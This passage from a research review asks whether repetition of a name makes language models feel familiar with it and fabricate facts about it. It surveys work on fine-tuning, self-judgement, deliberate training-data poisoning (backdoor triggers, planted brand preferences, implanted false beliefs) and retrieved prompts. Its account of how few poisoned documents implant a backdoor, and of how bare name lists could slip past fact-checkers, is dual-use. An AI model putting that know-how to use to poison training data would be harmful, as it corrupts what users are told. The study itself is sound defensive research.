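The result helps explain why Hu and colleagues found no extra errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. How often a name appears may matter less than what it appears with. Tong and colleagues found that phrases in real questions can also steer a model towards the wrong name. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right name in 37.9% of new samples on 91 questions about scientists that it had previously got wrong. Masking the phrase that most favoured the wrong scientist raised this to 52.4%, while masking a random phrase of the same length barely changed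 it (38.0%).

This suggests that bare lists could affect whether a model answers questions about Maren Oskeld and also what it makes up about her. If her name keeps appearing in lists of exhibitors in Bergen, a model that guesses her birthplace may well guess Bergen.

### Exposure before knowledge

A model can encounter a name many times before it learns anything about the person. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the wording varied between biographies. Because the name always came before the attributes, the researchers could measure a model's knowledge by how well it predicted them.

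The measure was the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right value. A model that has learned how common each birthplace is, but not who was born where, has an expected loss equal to the entropy of the birthplaces. With 100 equally common towns, that is ln 100, or about 4.6. A lower loss means the model has learned something about individuals, while a higher loss means it is confidently wrong. For example, a model that put 90% on one town picked at random and spread the rest evenly over the others would have an expected loss of about 6.8.

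The models learned in three phases. They quickly learned the overall frequencies, then stayed at the baseline for a long period, and only then began to recall facts about individuals. The period at the baseline grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this period, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the place where the answer begins.

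During that middle phase, the models were repeatedly exposed to the same names, several times in each biography, but could recall almost nothing about the people. If repeating a name were enough to produce confident guesses, the loss should have risen above the baseline, but it did not. The models became overconfident shortly afterwards, at about the time they started to learn real facts. The researchers observed this overconfidence in predictions about 16,000 people who were not in the training text.

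This is weak evidence against the simplest version of spoofing. A model without the attention patterns for using names may not recognise a name however often it appears in training, but a finished language model already has those patterns. These small models also had not learned to abstain, so there was no abstention for familiarity to suppress. Their overconfidence about unseen people shows that a model can fabricate facts about a name it has never seen, as long as it has learned to supply facts about other people.

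The models were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training text. They gave their top answer a lower probability and spread more probability over other values. An abstention mechanism could use that gap to decide when not to answer. But the models had both seen the names of the people in the training text and learned facts about them, so it is unclear which of the two made them more confident.

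### Repetition that stops teaching

Repeating the same text too many times can reduce a model's recall of the facts in it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a Llama model with a billion parameters trained on the same documents about entities 100 times. Its predictions of the documents improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed to a low level.

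Knowledge clearly did not track exposure here, which supports the third link in the argument, that repetition need not increase knowledge. However, accuracy on unrelated tasks also dropped sharply within the first five to ten passes, so the training probably damaged the model in general and may have damaged its familiarity signal too. Repetition doesn't always do this much harm. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) also used up to 100 passes and reports partial success, though its models still hallucinated on more than 5% of the facts they had trained on.

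The form of the text matters as well as the number of passes. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents about invented events in the style of news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, along with structured outlines of details such as people and places. They mixed this fiction into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%. The outlines did the least to improve the models' answers to questions about the events, even though the models saw them more often because the collection was smaller. At rates of 50% and 100%, the models seemed to memorise the wording without learning anything they could use in answers.

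So a model can learn less from many readings of a list of names and details than from fewer readings of varied prose. Three hundred lists of exhibitors could therefore plausibly increase a model's exposure to Oskeld without teaching it much about Oskeld, though the outlines in this experiment stated facts and the exhibitor lists would not.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new knowledge encourages hallucinations. Kang and colleagues argued the same year that the unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning control how a model hallucinates. Several researchers favored the explanation that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, including those whose answers it doesn't know, so it learns to answer regardless. In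 the earlier sketch, this would lower the threshold τ for every name.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the original experiment and proposed a different explanation. They sorted questions by whether a model always or never answered them correctly under several prompts. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these other facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

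Their next experiment used invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It forgot more as the number of places with city-like names grew, but the codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. A learned habit of answering should have caused similar forgetting in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar-looking names.

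They count any wrong answer to a question the model used to get right as a hallucination. Such errors involve the same gap between familiarity and knowledge as spoofing, but here knowledge of Milan falls while its name presumably stays as familiar as before. This doesn't settle whether fine-tuning also makes the model less likely to abstain, because the model could originally answer all the test questions. If it does, a general habit of answering remains a reasonable explanation.

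Kaplan and colleagues avoided most of the forgetting with self-distillation, which adds a penalty when the model's outputs drift from those of an earlier copy. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Training only the attention layers protected old facts equally well, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

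The direct test needs to allow for this interference. Repeating hundreds of realistic invented names could damage what the model knows about real people, and the extra errors could look like the result of familiarity. The amount of training can cause the same confusion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that hallucination in continual pretraining worsened as the number of updates to the model increased, regardless of batch size or the amount of data. Names with and without facts should therefore go into a single training run, so that both groups share the same updates.

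### Better answers, worse self-judgement

Kaplan and colleagues asked whether a model still gives the right answers after an update. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked whether it can still tell which of its answers will be right. They borrowed the name from the psychology of memory, including the arithmetic experiments of Reder and Ritter, but use it only for a measurable output. They ask the model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compute

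$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

They then check whether the model's actual answer is correct. The AUROC is the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher J than one it gets wrong.

Fu and colleagues trained seven models on trivia questions with their answers and tested them on other trivia questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC fell in six. The last two columns of the table show how much the rates of the two kinds of self-judgement error changed, in percentage points.

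| Model | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | AUROC before and after | Says it can answer, but is wrong | Says it can't answer, but is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | +2 | 0.519 → 0.503 | −27 | +13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +6 | 0.529 → 0.494 | +6 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | +12 | 0.739 → 0.519 | +10 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | +7 | 0.724 → 0.682 | −15 | +19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | +6 | 0.762 → 0.766 | +9 | −4 |
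| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | +4 | 0.819 → 0.793 | +11 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | +2 | 0.672 → 0.634 | −11 | +9 |

After training, four of the seven models became more overconfident, meaning they more often said they could answer questions they got wrong. If training simply made questions look familiar, all seven should have. The other three became less overconfident but more often said they couldn't answer questions they would have got right. The 3B model made both errors more often. The two smallest models could barely judge what they could answer even before training, so their falls in AUROC mean little.

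The gains in accuracy may not reflect new knowledge either. The test questions were not in the training set, so most of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer trivia questions. A separate experiment did insert 200 new facts by editing a model's weights directly. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while the AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. But the model had answered only about seven of the 200 correctly before the edit, too few to estimate the first AUROC precisely.

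Fu and colleagues also looked for the layers where the self-judgement forms. They corrupted the subject of a question, restored the model's original activations one layer at a time, and noted where the yes-or-no judgement recovered. In the 7B model, recovery was strongest about two thirds of the way through the layers. The entity latents that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B were clearest about a third of the way through. The two studies used different methods and models, but a judgement that forms late could draw on the familiarity of the name along with other information.

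### Retraining the judgement

Training the models on the self-judgement question after the knowledge training raised the AUROC above its original level in all seven. The full repair goes further and has three stages:

1. The model answers each training question 32 times. Where an answer is wrong, the researchers replace only the wrong words and train the model on those words alone, leaving the rest of its response as it was. They save copies of the model along the way.
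2. A separate set of added parameters learns to predict whether each saved copy gets each question right. The same question can have the label "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so memorising one label per question does not work.
3. The model practises reasoning, judging whether it can answer, and then either answering or explaining why it can't. A correct answer to a question within its ability earns 2 points, and a wrong answer to one beyond its ability loses 2. A valid explanation for declining a question beyond its ability earns half a point, while declining one it could have answered loses a point.

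The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the training set.

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Says it can answer, when it is wrong | Says it can't, when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

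Ordinary training on the same questions did much worse, lowering accuracy on new questions to 54.6% and the AUROC to 0.519, although the AUROC averaged 0.627 over three reruns. The repair clearly helped, but the repaired model still predicted that it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong. The method also did not work at all for training two older Llama 2 models to predict whether they could answer a question.

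A model's judgements about what it knows can become less accurate if they aren't retrained when the model is updated. In a test with three successive updates, Fu and colleagues trained one set of judgement parameters only after the first update. By the third, this set output "yes" for 75% of the questions the model got wrong, up from 46%. A set retrained after every update output "yes" for 20%. A developer who updates a model regularly could therefore weaken its abstention without repeating any particular name.

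Even a retrained judgement depends on things other than knowledge. Fu and colleagues examined 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts. J averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. The model seems to judge a wrong answer it produces consistently much as it judges a right one, as the accessibility account of human judgement would predict. In another set of questions, adding a false but related sentence to the prompt also raised J, from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell by a point.

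A model may know a fact even when it fails to answer a question about it. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models definitions and asked for the words. When a model failed 21 times in a row, it could usually still pick the word out of four options. In English, giving the first letter raised success by 50 percentage points compared with trying again. The models' own reports did not distinguish the words they could recognise from those they could not. An experimenter who wants to show that repetition left knowledge unchanged should therefore test recall in several ways.

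### Training on the model's own mistakes

A model can also generate the repeated text itself. In reinforcement learning, it writes several attempts at a question, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but training reinforces the whole attempt, including any false statements in the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona in its reasoning, then correctly answers "Mount Everest".

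They trained six open models on two sets of factual questions and used another model to pick out false statements from the reasoning. Between a quarter and just over half of the sentences contained one. Each false statement became a multiple-choice question with the falsehood among the options. If a(t) is 1 when the version of the model at checkpoint t chooses the falsehood and 0 otherwise, the memorisation score is

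$$m = \text{average of } a(t) \text{ after the model wrote it} \;-\; a(t) \text{ just before training on it}.$$

The score averaged 4.83 percentage points for false statements in rewarded attempts and 0.17 for false statements about questions outside the training set, which earned no reward. After a second round of training, the models still retained most of what they had memorised. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point reduced the score by only half a point.

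In the experiments on general trivia, the models memorised false claims they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not. This fits the idea that training preserves little information about a claim's source. Students who remembered the reading list could discount a familiar name, but a model trained on "Everest is in Arizona, no, that's wrong" seems to retain the claim better than the correction.

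Is this self-made repetition? The count of exposures is small, because the main training run used each question only once. The strength of each exposure varies a great deal, though. The training method scores each attempt against the others in its group, typically as

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a weight of 2.6. If seven are correct, each gets 0.4. Memorisation was indeed strongest on the hardest questions, where correct attempts were rare. So a single strongly rewarded sentence may do what many ordinary mentions would do, and the questions a model knows least about are where this is most likely.

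The result also makes fabrication harder to distinguish from copying. Because the training text includes the model's own fabrications, the first false statement would count as a hallucination under the definition that Bang and colleagues use, but a later repetition of it would not. The repetition may be worse for a user, because the model is likely to give it more consistently, and the results from Fu and colleagues suggest that consistent wrong answers make a question look more answerable.

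Atmakuru and Goyal found signs of this when they replaced one option with "None of the above", making that the right choice. After training on a false statement, the models chose "None of the above" 7.2 percentage points less often on average. Atmakuru and Goyal call this a fall in abstention, but rejecting the listed answers is different from saying "I don't know". There was no consistent change for the unrewarded statements.

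That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name, since training reinforced both the false claim and the name of its subject. A useful third group would be false claims that involve the same entities but that the models had never written. If the models also became less willing to reject those, some of the effect would come from exposure to the name.

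## Planting text in training data on purpose

Anyone who publishes on the web can try to influence what future models learn. Researchers call it *poisoning* when somebody puts text into a model's training data to change its behaviour. A person who wanted Maren Oskeld to seem well known could publish those three hundred lists of exhibitors deliberately. The poisoning experiments described here planted false facts, brand preferences, and phrases that make a model misbehave, rather than lists like these, but they still help show how much repetition it takes to change a model. In one of them, training on falsehoods also had the side effect of making unrelated invented names seem real to the model.

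### Replacing facts the model already knew

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether repeating a falsehood can displace a fact that a model has already learned. They gave each question a right answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "a puck" and "a ball" for what hockey players hit. They expressed both answers in many styles, from news reports to forum posts, and continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 of these questions. The *poison ratio* is the share of passages that contain the wrong answer.

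At a ratio of 0.1, the models gave the planted wrong answer 5–9% of the time. The rate was 27–33% at 0.5 and over 55% at 0.9 and above, peaking at about 64% in the largest model. Churina and colleagues write in their abstract that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" flips over 55% of responses, which overstates the result at 0.5. The ratio is a share of a small corpus about only these 52 items, so even 0.1 means that one in ten passages about the puck calls it a ball. That would be a high share of wrong passages for a well-known fact on the open web.

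To follow the change inside the models, they compared the probabilities of the right answer y⁺ and the wrong answer y⁻ to a question x:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

A negative value means the model prefers the falsehood. The preference tended to stay level for a long time and then flip quickly. When every passage was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The flip appeared mostly in late layers, and copying the unpoisoned model's activations into those layers restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. The familiarity latents in Gemma 2 were clearest in much earlier layers. Poisoning may therefore have changed which answer the model retrieved without affecting its recognition of the entity. However, these measurements came from the end of the prompt, where a change at the name itself would be hard to see.

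The experiment can't test familiarity, because cheetahs, gold and Paris were familiar to the models from the start. Changing the ratio changed what the passages claimed about an item, but changed how often they mentioned it little or not at all. The results also don't separate abstentions from irrelevant replies, because Churina and colleagues counted any reply that matched neither answer as ambiguous, including "I don't know". The ambiguous category stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout.

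The poisoning also did some general damage. Scores on a commonsense reasoning test fell sharply, far more than after similar training on unpoisoned text, although the abstract describes overall performance as intact.

Most of the wrong answers were copies of the planted text, so they are poor evidence for the fourth link, that the answer is fabricated. But when the researchers asked lightly trained models to justify a planted answer, the models gave coherent but false reasons, such as helium having four protons. After more training, the answers were still wrong, and the explanations broke down into loops and fragments.

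### How many documents it takes

The best-known figure in this field, 250 poisoned documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a particular trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

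With 250 poisoned documents the attack worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not work. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model on the usual amount of text and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The number of documents mattered and their share hardly did. (A general loss of quality is different, and grows with the share of corrupted text, as Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found.)

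That figure does not apply to other kinds of planted content. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting a false fact by fine-tuning typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and less plausible facts benefited from more documents. With the amount of training held constant, repeating a much smaller set of documents more often worked about as well for the more plausible facts. But for one implausible fact, cutting the set from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 lowered the model's measured belief from 80% to 50%.

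### Why a trigger phrase differs from a familiar name

I don't think the comparison with 250 documents shows that three hundred lists of exhibitors would be enough to spoof Oskeld's name, mainly because the lists differ from those documents in what follows the phrase.

A trigger is a string that rarely occurs elsewhere and is always followed by the same kind of text. Every poisoned document therefore trains the model to produce that kind of text after the trigger, and no clean document counteracts this. In a list of exhibitors, Oskeld's name is followed by another exhibitor's name, so the list gives the model no example of answering a question about her. Such lists could affect its answers only indirectly, by raising the familiarity signal and so weakening a tendency to abstain that the model learned elsewhere.

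A familiar name such as Boeing also differs from a trigger in that it occurs in a huge number of documents, followed by all sorts of text. Planted text has to compete with all of it. Oskeld's name has no such competition, which makes it more like a trigger.

The trigger experiments offer some support for the first link, that repetition raises familiarity. In further tests with other planted behaviours, Souly and colleagues found that strings resembling the trigger mostly failed to set off the behaviour, so a model can evidently learn to pick out one specific string. But recognising the trigger helped the model predict the text that followed, while recognising Oskeld's name in a list helps it predict little beyond her surname.

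The pretraining experiments also used models that had not yet learned to abstain, and the researchers did not test whether the planted behaviour persists after realistic post-training. In one test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

### What later training removes

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted brand preferences in small language models during pretraining. At least in the larger of these models, the preferences mostly disappeared when the researchers turned the base models into assistants. Before these tests, they estimated by simulation that planted comments could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a large open web crawl after filtering. By comparison, Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in one open training set.

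They then trained models on text containing a small proportion of comments that favoured one well-known brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured brand on new questions.

| Planted share of training tokens | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
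| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Increasing the planted text a hundredfold less than doubled its effect on the base model. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest share, 0.001%, was roughly 520,000 tokens. That is not far from the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents with triggers.

Both brands were familiar throughout, so the experiment measures preference, not recognition. Spoofed familiarity might also survive instruction tuning better than a preference does. In Gemma 2, later training seems to have tied abstention to a signal the base model already had. If lists of exhibitors had made Oskeld's name look familiar before that training, the model could learn to abstain on unfamiliar names and still answer questions about her. Graf and colleagues did not test anything like this.

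### When unrelated inventions start to seem real

The closest evidence on planted familiarity comes from *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a technique that safety researchers use to give models artificial beliefs. They train a model on documents that treat a false claim as true. The documents often describe invented companies, products or people.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested how this affects whether a model treats a name as real. They gave models openings such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Some of the invented names came from the training documents, but others, including tavoxidine, did not appear in them.

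The researchers trained some models the usual way, by training the finished model on the documents. Their alternative, *grafting*, trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The last column of the table is the average probability of "real" for real names minus the average for unrelated made-up names.

| Model | Training | Probability of "real" for invented names in the documents | Gap between real and unrelated made-up names |
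|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 25% | 87 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Finished model | 95% | 31 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted | 98% | 70 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 39% | 78 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Finished model | 95% | 23 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Grafted | 98% | 66 points |

The models came to treat the planted entities as real, but the documents contained facts about them as well as their names, so the rise reflects both exposure and knowledge. More oddly, the gap shrank because models trained in the usual way also became much more willing to call the unrelated names real, though nobody had repeated those names. Nutter and colleagues call this *reality drift*. It also affected famous fiction. The probability Qwen gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

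In the earlier sketch, reality drift looks more like a lower threshold τ for every name than a higher F for the repeated names. To distinguish these effects, an experimenter who planted Oskeld's name would need the control group of names that never appear in training.

Training a model on documents about a single false fact can have a similar effect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that this weakened a model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones.

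Nutter and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal representations to detect whether a statement is true, then applied them to statements that various entities exist. In Qwen, the usual training cut the gap between the probes' average scores for real and made-up entities from 30 points to 10. Most of the change came from real entities, whose average fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. So the model's answers shifted towards accepting invented names much more than its internal representation did. However, these probes measure truth, not familiarity, and the two could change differently.

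In a separate experiment, the researchers mixed the documents into an earlier stage of Qwen's training and did the instruction training afterwards, which is closer to what would happen to text planted on the web. The model still rated the planted entities as about 95% likely to be real, compared with 53% in a control model. It rated unrelated made-up names only 5 percentage points higher than the control did, so it had not become much more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real in general. Belief in the planted entities survived later training far better than the brand preferences did. However, the instruction training used only 200,000 examples, a small fraction of what a commercial model receives.

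Labelling the documents also limited the drift. When Nutter and colleagues put a tag at the start of each one, the probability of "real" for unrelated made-up names fell from 59% to 28%, though the planted behaviour also weakened. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts and put a tag stating the relevant fact before each document. The model kept most of its ability to tell real entities from invented ones. This resembles the false fame experiments, in which people who remembered where they had read a name could discount its familiarity. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to believe the documents only when the tag was present. Either way, text planted on the web would have no tag to limit the drift.

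All these tests force a choice between "real" and "fictional". A model that labels Orrenhaus Labs "real" might still answer "I don't know" when asked who founded it, so reality drift is not yet evidence that the model abstains less.

### An invented eye condition

Chatbots in public use have described at least one deliberately planted fictional entity as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented *bixonimania*, a condition supposedly linked to computer screens. Her team began circulating it in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by *Nature*. By April, Google's Gemini was telling users that "Bixonimania is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light", and Microsoft's Copilot called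 it intriguing and relatively rare.

The papers were obvious fakes. One contained a statement that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Researchers elsewhere still cited the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

It is unclear whether the chatbots got the name from training or live search. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the experiment demonstrates how text reaches models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. She also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. Live search is more likely because the first answers appeared within a few months of the first posts, and new training data usually takes longer to reach a released model. The Columbia Journalism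 Review has reported that chatbots with search do not use it for every question, so different answers may have had different sources.

NDTV reported that the chatbots' answers began to change after Osmanovic Thunström posted about the experiment. Live search could explain the change, but a newer model could also have changed Gemini's answers, since Google attributed the original ones to an earlier model.

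Bixonimania is a weak example of spoofing by either route. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she had not run a mass campaign and "just sprinkled a tiny, little bit", so there was little repetition. The posts and papers also contained material the chatbots could repeat. Some users received the diagnosis after describing only their symptoms, which familiarity with the name can't explain, since their questions didn't include it.

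### Planting a fact and planting a name

A model that repeats a planted false fact is copying an answer it was given rather than fabricating one. *LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 study of planting knowledge through users' ratings of a model's replies, used invented entities such as "Wag", an African jungle animal. It paired the question "What is Wag?" with replies that gave the animal properties such as three tails.

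If the planted text gives Oskeld's birthplace, a model that learns from it should keep giving that town. If the text only includes Oskeld's name in lists, the model's answer has to come from something else, and it would probably vary more from one attempt to the next, as people's guesses about Yale did. Consistent answers would not prove that the model copied the birthplace from planted text, though, because a strong association between Oskeld and Bergen, where the glass fair takes place, could produce the same invented birthplace every time.

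Copying and fabrication can also occur together. The models that invented reasons for a planted chemical fact had copied the fact itself. A planted biography that gives Oskeld's birthplace could likewise lead a model to invent her date of birth. As with Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy, that would not show that the name alone was enough to cause the invention.

Planting bare names would be of little use to an attacker who wants to spread a particular message, because the attacker can't control what the model invents about them. It might suit someone who wants a model to be unreliable about a particular person or company, and the planted text would contain no false statements for a fact-checker to find. However, the ordinary filters that Graf and colleagues describe remove repetitive pages and favour normal prose, so many bare lists might never reach training. The lists that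 do get through are more likely to come from directories, catalogues and conference programmes, whose publishers don't intend to influence a model.

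## Repetition in the prompt and in retrieved documents

Exhibitor lists that are absent from a model's training text can still appear in its prompt. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches the web or a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. If someone asks where Maren Oskeld was born, the search might return only twenty exhibitor lists that name her. Adding these lists to the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so any effect on the familiarity signal ends when the text leaves the prompt.

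The model can then give a wrong answer in three ways. If a retrieved page gives her birthplace as Turin and the model answers "Turin", it has copied a supplied claim. If the user asks why she left Turin, where she never lived, and the model gives a reason, it has accepted a false premise. If the pages contain only her name and the model still names a town, it has invented a detail. Only the invented detail is spoofing, and only if the model would have declined to answer without the lists.

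Models accept false premises even without repetition. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 coding requests that no program could satisfy. The models wrote code with no basis in 54% of responses and refused in 31%. The rate of baseless code ranged from 23% for the best model to 90% for the worst. A test of repeated names therefore has to use questions that assume nothing false about the entity, or it will mostly measure the tendency to accept false premises.

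### What a second mention can change

A language model's internal state at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The user's question often comes after the documents, so the state at "Oskeld" in the question can include information from every earlier mention of the name.

Some attention heads specialise in copying. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely, so once "Maren Oskeld" has appeared in the text, the pieces of the surname become easy to predict. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports this kind of effect. Models were much better at writing out a name from an internal representation of it when the name also appeared in the context. But Ferrando and colleagues found almost no relationship between a token's predictability and their known-name latent, so easier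 prediction alone probably doesn't raise the familiarity signal.

The model's state at a later mention may also record that the name has occurred before. The known-name latent might respond to this, since a name that recurs in a document usually belongs to someone the document is about. This is a guess, but spoofing in a prompt would require it to be true.

The text may also supply facts about the entity, as a list of exhibitors at a glass fair would. Those facts could raise the signal too, so a rise in the signal would be poor evidence about the effect of repetition.

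Documents might reduce abstention without affecting familiarity. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chat format contributes to the model's tendency to decline. That tendency may be weaker when the prompt is full of documents, because such a prompt looks more like a reading exercise than a bare question does. The model would then answer more often even if F(Oskeld) had not changed.

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to put an invented name in a prompt once, five times or fifty times, ask a question the prompt doesn't answer, and record the known-name latent's activation and how often the model abstains. It requires no training and could run on a small open model. The existing experiments repeat claims rather than bare names, or add documents without counting the mentions.

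### Repeating a claim about an invented entity

The closest published work uses invented entities, so the models have no stored facts about them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models pairs of tables describing the same invented person, building or product. The tables in each pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two. They showed each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders.

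Each table could carry a source, such as a government registry or a social media user. The effect of the sources is the change in probability they cause:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

Here A is the value in the first table. The models generally favoured government sources over social media users. Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side extra support in three ways and measured how much SP changed.

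| Support for the social media value | Average change in SP, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| Same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table, naming two users | 6.2 |

All 13 models switched to the social media value when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. Naming a second user in the heading of a single table had little effect. So the models responded mainly to repetition of the text and hardly to the number of sources that agreed.

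The models gave the duplicate extra weight even though the source of each copy was printed above it. This counts against one prediction from the false fame experiments, where people tested immediately could discount a name they remembered reading. Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect but mostly didn't restore their original preference for government sources. Additional training worked better. Combined with a prompt to consider the sources, it cut one measure of the effect in Gemma 3 4B from 45.9 points to 9.6.

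But these models were copying a claim from the prompt. Both tables described the same entity, so greater familiarity with its name could not favour one date of birth over the other. The experiment therefore shows that repetition in a prompt can strongly influence a model's answer, but it doesn't show that repetition affects the familiarity signal.

It also doesn't show whether repetition makes models abstain less. In a separate test without repeated tables, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which is the right choice when two unattributed tables disagree. Eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%, so repetition could not have lowered that probability much. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%, so it is a much better model for testing whether a second copy of a table, or just of the name, lowers that probability.

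### Do models rate repeated statements as truer?

In 2023, Griffin and colleagues tested for the illusory truth effect in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The model rated repeated statements as more true, but not as more interesting, important or positive.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, reused the same 100 statements, which are not online, with four newer models. Their experiment had two phases in a single conversation:

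1. The model played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts each, and could comment on, reshare or ignore each post. One statement appeared in all five feeds. The other 15 posts each appeared once.
2. The model then rated four statements from 1 to 7. One was the repeated statement and the other three were new.

Each conversation asked for one kind of rating: truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The last three help separate illusory truth from *mere exposure*, a general preference for familiar things. If repetition raises every rating, the model is not responding to truth in particular. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings, with ten sets of feeds per statement, three runs of each, and two randomness settings for the output of three of the models.

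The table shows the average rating for repeated statements minus the average for new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The first two results for GPT-5-nano are indistinguishable from zero. The model rated posts slightly less interesting when they were repeated five times. The randomness setting made no difference in any of the models where it varied.

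The effect was larger for statements a model doubted. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line for each model,

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + (r - 4) \times \text{tilt},$$

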